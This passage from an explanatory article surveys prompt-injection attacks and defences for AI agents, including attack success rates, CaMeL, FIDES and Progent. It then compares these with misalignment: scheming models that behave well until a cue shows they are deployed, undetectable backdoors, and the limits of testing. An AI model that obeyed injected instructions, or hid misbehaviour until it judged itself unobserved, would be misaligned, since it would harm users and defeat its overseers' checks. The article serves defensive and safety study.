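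These rates may not apply directly to products. The search had access to the detectors' confidence scores, which a stranger sending emails normally doesn't, although the human contestants had less information and did better. The underlying models are also old now. Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because the attack could not have worked against them in most of the scenarios. They advise anyone who evaluates a defence to make a serious effort to break it.

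### One attempt, ten and a hundred

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published a chart of attack success rates by number of attempts. Willison (2025) transcribed the figures in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. The rates for Opus 4.5 were 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred, compared with 12.5%, 60.7% and 92.0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

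According to Anthropic's system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, the security firm Gray Swan built the test from attacks collected in an online arena where thousands of skilled people try to break models. It selected attacks that had worked on several models. These attacks were strong, but nobody had tailored them to Opus 4.5. The benchmark includes direct attacks and jailbreaks as well as injections hidden in outside data. The launch chart's title refers to "prompt-injection style attacks", so it is unclear which of these the three figures cover.

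If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once 38% of the time and a hundred would succeed 99% of the time. The reported 63% is far lower. The likeliest reason is that scenarios differ. If scenario $i$ has its own success probability $p_i$, the share of $m$ scenarios that fall within $k$ attempts is

$$1-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(1-p_i)^k.$$

Attacks succeed early in the easy scenarios, so later attempts go into the hard ones. Even a very crude model of this fits the data, in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the rest.

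| Attempts | Reported | Every scenario at 4.7% | 63% of scenarios at 7.5%, the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

On this reading, no actual user faces the 4.7% rate. An office with a vulnerable set-up would almost certainly be compromised within a hundred attempts, while one with a resistant set-up would be safe from these attacks.

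The curve may also flatten because similar attempts tend to fail together. And 63% may not be a ceiling. If the resistant scenarios had a one-in-10,000 chance of being breached per attempt, rather than zero, a hundred attempts would breach only about 1% of them, and the chart would look much the same. Anthropic expected determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses to do better than the benchmark.

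### Newer models and other settings

The same system card reports tests with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that adapts its attacks to the model. In coding tasks against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking (a mode that lets the model reason at length before it acts), Shade's success rate was 0.3% with one attempt and 10.0% with 200. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly attributes the 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% figures to this coding test. The difference between the two sets of figures gives a fair idea of how much the measured failure rate depends on the choice of test.

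When Opus 4.5 operated a computer through its screen, Shade's success rate after 200 attempts was 0% with extended thinking on and 28.6% with it off. All the 200-attempt rates in this test are multiples of one fourteenth, so it probably had 14 scenarios. Zero successes in 14 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate as high as 19%. Anthropic concluded that it needed stronger attacks.

In February 2026, VentureBeat reported the results for the next model, Opus 4.6. In a coding environment, it resisted all 200 attempts. On a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The increase over its predecessor's rates might mean that Opus 4.6 was weaker here, but a better attacker would produce the same increase.

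Rates have since fallen a long way. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5's browser agent across 129 scenarios in July 2026. On a general Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect injection, which arrives through outside data. None of these tests repeats the one from November 2025, so the gap between 33.6% and 2.0% doesn't measure the size of the improvement, but the direction is clear. By the rule of three, zero successes in 129 scenarios is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, and that bound applies only to scenarios and attackers like those in the test.

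### A filter that leaked nothing

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) compared nine configurations. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters off, a system prompt that contained three secrets, such as a database access code. A second copy of the model played a user who tried to extract them. It sent ten attacks per round and built each round on what had worked before.

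With no defence, the model soon gave up its whole prompt. The other defences that depended on the model's judgement took longer to fail:

| Defence | Round in which the attacker broke it |
|---|---|
| Screening the input with fixed patterns and a model | 39 |
| Rules in the prompt against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Tags that mark user input as data | 84 |
| Telling the model that the system prompt has priority | 247 |
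| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |

Leaks typically stayed small for many rounds, and then the attacker got nearly everything at once. After 25 rounds, the defence that lasted longest had leaked in only 0.4% of cases, and never more than a fragment of its instructions.

The two configurations that never leaked both included an output filter, ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report zero leaks in 15,000 attacks on them, although they describe six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000. If the attacks were independent, the rule of three would put the leak rate below 0.02%. But each attack was built from earlier ones, so the effective sample is smaller. The bound also applies only to this attacker.

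If the filter's code is correct and every reply passes through it, no reply can contain the text the filter looks for, whatever the attacker writes and however often. This is a much stronger claim than the 15,000 attacks can support, and they add little to it beyond a check that the code works.

That claim covers only exact text, though, and so did the test. The program that scored the attacks searched for the same kind of match as the filter, so it could hardly have found a leak that the filter had let through. A reply that reworded or encoded a secret would have passed the filter and scored zero, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The attacker also saw only scores of zero, which gave it little information for improving its attacks. In the office manager's case, a filter that blocks the exact text of the staff records would not stop the assistant from telling a stranger, in its own words,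 what a colleague earns.

The scoring also makes the trained defences look somewhat worse than they were. When the researchers combined all the defences except the filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks produced a leak, but none scored above 0.10, and a single secret was worth 0.30. The combination therefore leaked fragments of the prompt but, as far as the scorer could tell, no secrets. That matches the filter's record on secrets, although the combination faced a third as many attacks and nothing in its design guarantees the result. Deep and several co-authors work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's tools. Its simplest advice doesn't require them. It recommends keeping secrets out of the prompt so that the model has none to reveal.

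### A trained defence that measured zero

Other researchers have tried to give the model itself something like SQL's separation of command and value. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, proposed the provenance-aware transformer in September. The application labels every token with its source: the developer, the model itself, the user or an untrusted document. The model then uses the labels in its attention mechanism, which determines how much each token draws on every earlier one. In a standard model, the score for token $i$ attending to token $j$ depends only on their contents. The new design adds a term that depends on their sources, $r_i$ and $r_j$:

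$$\text{score}(i,j)=\frac{u_i\cdot v_j}{\sqrt{d}}+B(r_i,r_j).$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_j$ are vectors computed from the two tokens, and $d$ is the number of entries in each. At the start of the second training stage, $B$ is a large negative number, $-\delta$, wherever the user's or the model's tokens attend to untrusted ones. The model exponentiates scores to get weights, so this term multiplies the untrusted token's weight by $e^{-\delta}$ before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. With $\delta=10$, that makes the weight about 22,000 times smaller before rescaling.

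Zhang and colleagues tested the design on four models. The design's failure rate was zero for all four on two sets of attacks unlike those in its training, and 0.05% or less on a third. With the same training but without the new components, failure rates were as high as 18%. Switching off the attention term in the finished models made most rates far higher, so the low rates depend on that term.

These zeros are based on less evidence than the filter's. The success rates on the smaller set are all multiples of one fifty-eighth, which suggests that it contains 58 attacks and that the upper bound on the true success rate is about 5%. On familiar kinds of attack, the rate was 0.5% to 0.7%. When the researchers used full access to the model's weights to optimize two existing attack methods against it, the rates were 1.44% and 1.56%, compared with about 50% for an undefended model. Nasr and colleagues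 would also want attacks designed for this particular defence, since general methods often miss a weakness that a person would spot.

The separation falls short of the architectural guarantee that Zhang and colleagues claim, because $e^{-\delta}$ is small rather than zero, training can change $B$, and no proof connects a small attention weight to a harmless action. The training data also labeled the injected words as untrusted and the rest of the document as trusted, but a real application has no way to identify which words in an email are the attack. If it labels the whole email as untrusted, the model suppresses the whole email, which is a problem for an assistant that is supposed to summarize it.

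### Raising the attacker's costs

A defence that eventually fails can still prevent much harm. If a gang sends one planted email to each of 10,000 assistants, a defence that cuts the success rate from 5% to 0.1% reduces the number compromised from 500 to ten. Most criminals have fewer resources than a research team with unlimited computing power, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

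Resistance also slows attackers down. In the tests by Deep and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked everything within ten rounds when they had no added defence, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak. Each model attacked a copy of itself, so part of the difference may be that Claude was a less effective attacker. But a real attacker who needs 3,000 messages instead of 100 gives the provider many more chances to notice and close the account.

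Defenses can make an agent much less useful. In the AgentDojo tests, PIGuard raised the median number of tries before an attack first succeeded from 13 to 46, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Better-trained models seem to gain security with less loss of usefulness. In browser tests that gave an adaptive attacker 100 tries per environment, Anthropic used new safeguards to cut the share of successful attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, but said that even 1% was a meaningful risk.

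The argument from cost is weakest when attackers can rehearse. An attacker with an account on the same product can make thousands of failed attempts there, where the victim can't see them, and send the office manager only the email that works. The cost of finding that email is spread over every victim. Narisetty and colleagues say that when attack success rates climb with repetition, the defence reduces incidents but does not bound them. How much that matters depends on what the agent can do once it is fooled. At ten cents an attempt, 10,000 attempts cost $1,000, which is too much to spend on reading one person's calendar but little compared with a large bank transfer.

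## Limiting what an injected agent can do by design

Preventing an email assistant from sending anything would stop it from leaking the staff records, but most customers want an assistant that sends email. Designers have therefore looked for ways to allow some messages and block others without relying on the model to recognise an attack, borrowing heavily from 1970s computer security.

### Reference monitors, least privilege and integrity labels

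A reference monitor is software that checks everything a program tries to do against a policy. J. P. Anderson described the idea in a 1972 study for the US Air Force and, as Narisetty and colleagues recount, set three requirements. Every action must pass through the monitor, and the monitor must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. In an AI agent, the monitor fits naturally between the model and the tools, because a language model's output has no outside effect until other software acts on it. A monitor there is an enforcement layer, meaning ordinary software outside the model that checks every action before it takes effect.

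Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, state the resulting guarantee as a theorem. The model proposes an action $a$ from a fixed list, with parameters $x$ in a context $c$. Ordinary code then computes

$$\sigma(a,x,c)\in\{\text{allow},\text{deny}\}$$

and runs the action only if the answer is "allow". If this code is correct and deterministic, and every action passes through it, then nothing the model writes can make the system run a denied action. The theorem follows almost immediately from its conditions, so the hard part is meeting them. Bhattarai and Vu also distinguish this "authorization security" from overall safety. Someone with permission to send email can send a harmful one, and so can an assistant that acts for them.

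The monitor still needs a policy. One source is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, a program should have only the permissions its job requires. To summarise unread mail, the assistant only needs to read mail. If the monitor refuses every other tool during that task, the stranger's request for staff records fails, however persuasive it is. But when the manager's task involves sending something, the assistant needs permission to send, and an attacker can try to redirect the message.

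Integrity labels deal with that case. In a model that K. J. Biba published in 1977, every piece of data has a level of trust. A program that reads less trusted data drops to that level and then cannot change anything at a higher level. Once the assistant has read the stranger's email, its requests are therefore trusted no more than the stranger is, and the monitor blocks the sensitive ones. Applied strictly, the rule would make the assistant nearly useless, since a single outside email would stop it from sending anything for the rest of the session. The newer designs avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

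### A program written before the email is read

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model processes untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by placeholder names and never receives their contents.

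Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, found a gap in this scheme. Suppose the office manager says, "Send the March invoice to the address in the latest email about it." The privileged model plans the task and uses the quarantined model to find the address. If an attacker wrote that email, an instruction planted in it can make the quarantined model return the wrong address. The invoice then goes to the attacker, even though the plan was what the manager wanted.

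*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) presents CaMeL, a system that closes the gap by tracking where each value came from. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, using the example of a meeting reminder. In the invoice example, it would work roughly as follows.

1. The privileged model receives the manager's request, but no emails, and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python:

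```
email = get_latest_email("March invoice")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the address", email)
invoice = get_file("March invoice")
send_email(to=address, attachment=invoice)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time. It fetches the email and labels it with its source and with the people allowed to read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The system accepts only an answer in the form of an email address, so a fooled model can return the wrong address but cannot issue a command.
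4. The interpreter stores the address and gives it the email's label, because the address was derived from the email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter passes the call, its arguments and their labels to a policy, which is a Python function that allows or denies the call. A typical policy would let the message go to a known, trusted address and otherwise ask the manager.

The stranger's original attack fails at the first step because the program has no line that fetches the staff records, and no email can add one. An attempt to redirect the invoice reaches the last step, where the policy catches it. As with a parameterized query, the system fixes the structure of the command before it handles any untrusted text. Unlike a database, it must also check the value that fills the gap, since a wrong address is as harmful as a wrong command.

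### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL guarantees that the system makes only tool calls that appear in the program written from the user's request, and that it makes no call that the policy, given the labels, denies. This holds even if an attacker finds a one-in-a-billion wording that completely controls the quarantined model, because the attacker can then only choose that model's answers. If the program contains a condition such as "if the sender asks for the invoice, send it", those answers can determine which branch runs, but they cannot add a new one.

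The guarantee holds only if the interpreter is correct, the policies forbid what the company wants forbidden, and the labels are right when data enters the system. These are part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold but that the proof does not establish. Narisetty and colleagues consider the labels the weakest part. For instance, CaMeL trusts the user's request, so if the manager pastes a stranger's text into it, the privileged model will treat that text as the manager's own words.

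Other harms fall outside the guarantee even when all its assumptions hold. The most common is probably false content. If the manager asks for a summary of unread mail, the program fetches the mail, has the quarantined model summarise it and displays the result. A planted instruction can make the summary omit a complaint or give a total of \$50 for a \$500 invoice. Every call was in the program and allowed by the policy, but the manager may act on the false summary. Preventing such text-to-text attacks is an explicit non-goal of CaMeL.

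Information can also escape through side channels. The labels follow values as the program copies them or computes with them, but the program's behaviour can reveal a value that it never sends. Suppose a program stops with an error if a salary is above a certain figure and otherwise loads an outside web page. The page's owner learns something about the salary from whether the request arrives. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated two similar leaks against their own system, one of which used an error that the attacker triggered. They also discussed leaks through timing, which their implementation mitigates. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes the problem partly to Python, whose errors can redirect a program and whose variables can change type as it runs, and recommends a language built for security instead.

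The CaMeL paper acknowledges that someone also has to write the policies, and that prompt injection is not fully solved. It also warns of user fatigue, in which people who see too many approval requests begin to approve everything. If a tired manager approves the attacker's address, the attacker gets the invoice even though CaMeL's guarantee holds. Willison calls the design the first credible mitigation that doesn't simply add more AI, but he is nervous about any system that needs its users to think about security policies.

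A policy that checks one call at a time also cannot express a rule about the whole task. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket closed or escalated before its agent finishes. This extension of CaMeL translates CaMeL's program into a finite-state model and checks such rules before any tool runs. If the program breaks a rule, the privileged model gets an example of the violation and tries again. The translation treats a loop as if it could run any number of times, so the check sometimes rejects a safe program.

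### Labelling the conversation: FIDES

CaMeL's privileged model writes the program without seeing any results. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft in which, as is more usual, the model sees the result of each action before choosing the next. FIDES gives every message in the conversation two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything derived from both kinds of data is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dee may read another, only Ben and Carl may read text that draws on both.

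The researchers then apply two rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if the decision to take it came from trusted data, and it may send information only to people allowed to read it. The second rule alone wouldn't prevent an injection, but it would limit what the injection could leak.

If the model read every email directly, the whole conversation would immediately become untrusted. So FIDES stores untrusted results in variables that the model can pass to a tool without reading their contents. When the model needs information from the contents, it can send a question to a quarantined model and restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a short list. A stranger's email could still cause a false answer about whether it contains a meeting request, but a yes or no cannot carry instructions. The company can then choose to let that one untrusted bit influence the calendar.

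The proof covers a property called explicit secrecy, which roughly means that confidential data never flows directly into anything an unauthorised observer can see. It doesn't cover what an observer might infer from which tools the agent used, in what order or how quickly. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger property that covers the choice and order of tools, but it would in effect ban every publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

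The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with a stock attack. The attack succeeded 152 times against a basic agent built on GPT-4o and never against FIDES with its policies switched on, although the benchmark's automatic scorer had counted three successes. When they read through the successes counted against all their designs, they found that the scorer had wrongly included some calls that the policy had blocked, some actions that the policy deliberately allowed, and some attacks that changed text without changing what the agent did.

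The zero is slightly less impressive than it sounds because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company has no list of the attacks it will face, so it must decide for itself which fields a stranger could write to.

### Permissions that can only shrink: Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) relies on least privilege and does not track where data came from. Its policies are lists of rules about tools and their arguments, such as "allow messages to Alice", and the system blocks any tool call that no rule allows. Few users would write such a list for every task, so a language model writes it from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted.

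Often the first list is too short. If the manager asks the assistant to work through a colleague's to-do list, nobody knows which tools it needs until it has opened the list. The model can therefore propose changes to the policy as the task goes on, and an attacker may try to influence these proposals. Let $A(P)$ be the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions, checks whether the proposed policy $P'$ satisfies

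$$A(P')\subseteq A(P).$$

A new policy that allows nothing the old one didn't takes effect automatically. Any other change needs approval. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement, because the agent's permissions can only shrink between approvals.

The property does not show that the first policy was good. It also does not stop an attacker who can reach their goal with calls the policy allows, or one who only wants to alter the agent's answer. Shi and colleagues put both kinds of attack outside Progent's scope.

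On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, but the researchers automatically approved every policy expansion to imitate a careless user, so monotonic confinement contributed nothing to the result. The 1.0% measures how well a language model writes policies while attackers try to mislead it. The rate was 2.5% when the first policy stayed fixed for the whole task, and zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer had little to read.

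*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that handwritten policies are error-prone and that automatic updates rely on a model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver addresses the second objection only if someone rejects the bad expansions.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an attack aimed at this weak point. Their injected text presented the malicious action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, to get the policy-writing model to add it to the list. They ran the experiment three times with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer.

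| Condition | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite disguise also made the agent less inclined to obey, so the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They used a single handwritten template and only eight user tasks in each of three settings. In one of those settings, no attack worked even without a defence. They did not try attacks optimised with access to the model's weights, or attacks that use only tools the policy already allows. They conclude that the result is consistent with deterministic enforcement being harder to beat than a detector, but does not establish it. (Their company, LaunchSafe, is building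 its own products on this approach.)

The attack that uses only permitted tools would be the most informative of the missing tests. Correct checking code already blocks every forbidden call, but it is uncertain how much damage an attacker can do with permitted calls.

### What the protection costs

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection succeeded within its threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker can see and do. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. Some of that expense is avoidable because the quarantined model can be smaller and cheaper than the privileged one, which has a harder job. In tests of Progent on Qwen2.5-7B, the defended agent needed about fifteen times as many model calls per task.

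FIDES lost more of its usefulness when it ran on GPT-4o with its policies on, as measured by the share of tasks it completed when nobody was attacking.

| Setting | Basic agent, no policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 47.6% |

Some of this loss came from the model, which mixed up variable names or opened data it didn't need. A better model makes fewer such mistakes, and the travel figure rose from 41% to 68% with OpenAI's o1. The rest comes from the rules themselves. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the integrity rule is meant to prevent. Because a label shows only where an instruction came from, the monitor can't tell whether the user would welcome it and has to treat a genuine bill and a forged one alike.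 Asking the user to approve each payment would let the agent complete the task, but the user would have more approvals to handle. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem for this kind of defence.

### One success in forty new cases

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Microsoft, the University of New South Wales and ETH Zurich, seems at first to count against CaMeL. It classifies injections by nine features, including whether the text is hidden from the user, whether the attack takes effect only under some condition and whether it concerns the same topic as the user's task. Of the 144 possible pairings of features, 19 never occurred in any of the nine benchmarks the study examined.

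The researchers then took 40 office cases from AgentDojo and had a model rewrite them so that every attack was conditional, stayed on the user's topic and changed only content. An attack that changes only content leaves the user's intended sequence of actions alone and targets what goes into a tool call or the final answer. They ran the original and rewritten cases on GPT-5.6-Luna, with and without various defences.

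None of the original attacks succeeded, even against the undefended model. Of the new attacks, 17.5% succeeded with no defence and 20% with MELON, the defence that runs the agent twice. A small trained detector and PromptArmor, which uses a model to remove injected instructions, each let through 7.5%. CaMeL let through the fewest, 2.5%.

In a set of 40, 2.5% is a single case. The exact 95% confidence interval for one success in 40 is about 0.06% to 13%, and the two filters failed only three times each, so the test cannot reliably rank the defenses. Each case also ran only once. In repeat experiments with other models, CaMeL failed once with Llama 3.3 and twice with GPT-4o mini.

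Chang and colleagues do not identify the case that succeeded or say whether a forbidden call went through. The design of the cases suggests that none did, since every attack was meant to work within the actions the user had authorised. One of their examples of a content-only attack asks the agent to add a sentence to its final answer, advising the user to write to an outside address for help with cloud files. CaMeL would display that sentence, but its guarantee does not cover the truth of its answers, so a successful attack of this kind would not have broken the guarantee.

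Some content-only attacks do change an argument, such as the recipient of an email, and CaMeL is supposed to check those. If one of them succeeded, the policy most likely permitted the attacker's value. The guarantee would have failed only if the interpreter ran a call that the policy had denied. The scorer may also have been wrong, as it was in some of the cases that Costa and colleagues checked by hand. The published results show no sign of a breach, but only a record of the run could rule one out. An attack success rate counts all these cases together, although a false sentence, a loose policy and a broken interpreter need different fixes.

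CaMeL did worse on usefulness in the same experiment. It completed 27.5% of the users' tasks on the new cases (11 of 40), while PromptArmor completed 90%. The 27.5% is not directly comparable with the earlier 77%, which came from a different model and the whole of AgentDojo. The loss relative to an undefended agent also varied with the model. With CaMeL, task completion fell from 35% to 25% on Llama 3.3 and from 70% to 32.5% on GPT-4o mini. A company whose assistant only summarises mail for its own staff would gain little from CaMeL, which does not protect the summary, and would probably do better with PromptArmor's filter. For an assistant that can pay invoices, three successful attacks in 40 would be hard to accept, and the company might reasonably tolerate many unfinished tasks in exchange for a rule on payments that no email can change.

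## How far misalignment resembles prompt injection

Misalignment can cause some of the same errors as prompt injection, even without an attacker. CaMeL's interpreter would apply its payment policy to a wrong address whether the address came from a stranger's email or a quirk of training. But the two problems differ in ways that affect what tests and designs can establish, so not every lesson from prompt injection carries over to misalignment.

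| | Prompt injection | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Where the unwanted goal comes from | Someone writes it into text that the model reads | Training leaves it in the model |
| Who searches for failures | Attackers, who learn from each attempt | Perhaps nobody, though training can favour failures that graders miss |
| Whether a failure is visible | Victims often miss it, but the planted text remains as evidence | It may look like good work, and there is no planted text to find |
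| Whether anyone can undo it | The developer can block the attack but cannot recall leaked records | The developer can retrain the model, if the failure comes to light in time |
| Whether copies fail together | One wording works on many copies, but each has to read it | All copies have the same weights and may respond to the same cue |

The average failure rate understates the importance of the last row. Suppose 10,000 offices each run a copy of the email assistant, and each copy leaks records on one day in 1,000. If the copies fail independently, about ten offices have a leak on a typical day, and the developer soon hears of it. If the copies all respond to one shared cue, no office has a leak for nearly three years on average, and then all 10,000 have one on the same day.

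Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* compares human spies in an AI company with models that secretly work against it. A randomly chosen colleague who reviews a spy's work is unlikely to be a spy too, but a second copy of a scheming model, used as a reviewer, may well be scheming. The similarity between copies also helps the developer, because catching one can reveal a great deal about the rest.

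### How failures come to be selected

One argument for the parallel is that developers rely on the same kind of training for both problems. Nobody can list every email the assistant should act on, or everything the office manager would object to. Developers instead train the model on examples and ratings, and hope the resulting tendencies extend to new cases. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, points out that such methods are good at improving average performance but give no strong guarantee about the worst case.

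In prompt injection, attackers look for the worst case. Misalignment has no such attacker, but its failures may not be random either. Developers retrain a model when a test exposes a fault, so the faults that remain tend to be the ones their tests miss. If a second model scores the assistant's answers during training, the training also pushes the assistant towards answers the scorer overrates, including wrong answers whose errors the scorer cannot detect. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that many alignment proposals depend on such helper models and will fail if the main model exploits them. The risk is highest where the helper supplies the training signal, and lower where it only checks the finished model.

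Greater capability may not remove such weaknesses. FAR.AI's researchers tested this on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. They trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. Go is only one game, but KataGo's training is entirely aimed at resisting an opponent.

### A cue that no test contains

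Suppose training has left the email assistant with a tendency to leak staff records when a certain cue is present, and never otherwise. The cue might be a date after the end of testing, or an inbox too large and untidy for a developer to have invented. Let $c$ be the share of test inboxes that contain the cue, and $q$ the chance of a leak when it is there. The chance that $n$ tests all come out clean is

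$$(1-cq)^n.$$

If the cue always causes a leak and appears in even one test inbox in a million, a large enough test will probably catch it. If $c$ is zero, the expression equals 1 and the measured failure rate is zero at any sample size $n$.

Suppose that one real inbox in 1,000 contains the cue. At a million runs a day, the assistant leaks records 1,000 times a day. After 10,000 clean tests, the rule of three would have put the upper limit at 300 leaks a day. A billion clean tests would lower that limit to one leak in about eleven months, but the assistant would still leak records 1,000 times a day. The calculation is correct for inboxes like those in the tests, but all the leaks come from inboxes that contain the cue.

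An untested language or office could cause the same mismatch, but it would be an unlikely coincidence for the assistant to fail on everything the developer left out and on nothing else. That pattern would not be a coincidence if the model's behaviour depended on whether it was being tested. The extreme case is *deceptive alignment*, also called scheming, in which a model works out how its trainers want it to behave and complies until it finds signs that training is over.

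*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this kind of threat an agentic insider and concludes that no evaluation before release can detect one. That is true only because the survey defines an agentic insider as an agent that behaves correctly under evaluation. A real model might misbehave in response to a cue that testers can reproduce, such as the date on the computer or the mess of a real inbox. Other cues are much harder to fake. If the model leaks records only when they are genuine and the message will really reach an outsider, a test that fully reproduced those conditions would itself leak genuine records.

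### Backdoors that testing cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some models, it is infeasible to find the cue by studying the model before the cue appears. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model behave differently when an input contains a secret trigger. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, and the bank wants to rule this out.

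One of their two constructions works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone can check it with a public key. The dishonest company adds a signature checker that reads one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's decision; otherwise, the model works normally.

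Even with the model's full code, the bank cannot feasibly find an input on which the altered and original models differ, so submitting applications will not reveal this backdoor. Finding such an input would require forging a signature, which takes about $2^{128}$ attempts at a common level of security. A billion attempts a second since the Big Bang would have covered about a trillionth of them. The bank might, however, notice the signature checker in the code, because this construction does not hide it.

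The other construction does hide the backdoor from someone who can read every weight, but it applies only to certain small networks with one hidden layer. The weights into that layer are random and stay fixed during training. The company uses the agreed algorithm and data but draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. It can then flip the model's answer by adding a key to the input, and no efficient method can distinguish the patterned weights from honestly drawn ones.

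The proofs rest on these assumptions:

- A dishonest trainer plants the backdoor deliberately.
- The inspector has limited computing power. Formally, the inspector's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.
- For the signature construction, one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.
- For the hidden construction, certain problems about grids of points, called lattices, are hard to solve. A version for another type of small network relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in noisy data.

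Most cryptographers accept the assumptions about one-way functions and lattices, and modern encryption depends on similar ones. The bigger concern is how much these small networks differ from a language model, in which training adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their hidden backdoors could survive further training. They show that the signature backdoor can, by rewriting the network so that the usual training method leaves it unchanged, which they can do for any network.

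The result shows that no amount of testing can certify every model from an untrusted maker. It gives no reason to expect a signature checker to arise by accident, so its relevance to alignment depends on how closely training resembles a dishonest maker.

### Treating training as the attacker

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), takes the resemblance as a working assumption. Paul Christiano and colleagues at ARC studied what developers could guarantee if training produced the worst possible model. This worst-case approach avoids having to predict what training will do, because a defence that works against every possible model also works against the real one. But no defence works against a completely unrestricted model, and any particular restriction may be unrealistic.

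Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, make the framing precise with a game. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs $D$ and a normal function $f$. Chance then picks a trigger $x^*$ from $D$, and the attacker builds a second function $f^*$ that gives a different answer on the trigger but almost nowhere else:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[f^*(x)\neq f(x)\big]\le\varepsilon,\qquad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*).$$

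The defender receives either the normal function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which it received. This is easier than the bank's task because the defender only has to judge the input at hand. A monitor that checks an assistant while it works is in the same position.

A defender with unlimited computing power almost always wins if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$, where $d$ measures how many examples a learner needs and is roughly the number of parameters in a neural network. The defender trains several new models on small samples of the suspect model's answers, then compares its answer on a given input with their majority vote. The samples probably miss the trigger, so the new models behave like the original function and the defender can spot an answer that differs from it. If the two functions differed much more often than $1/d$, ordinary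 training would probably have revealed the difference.

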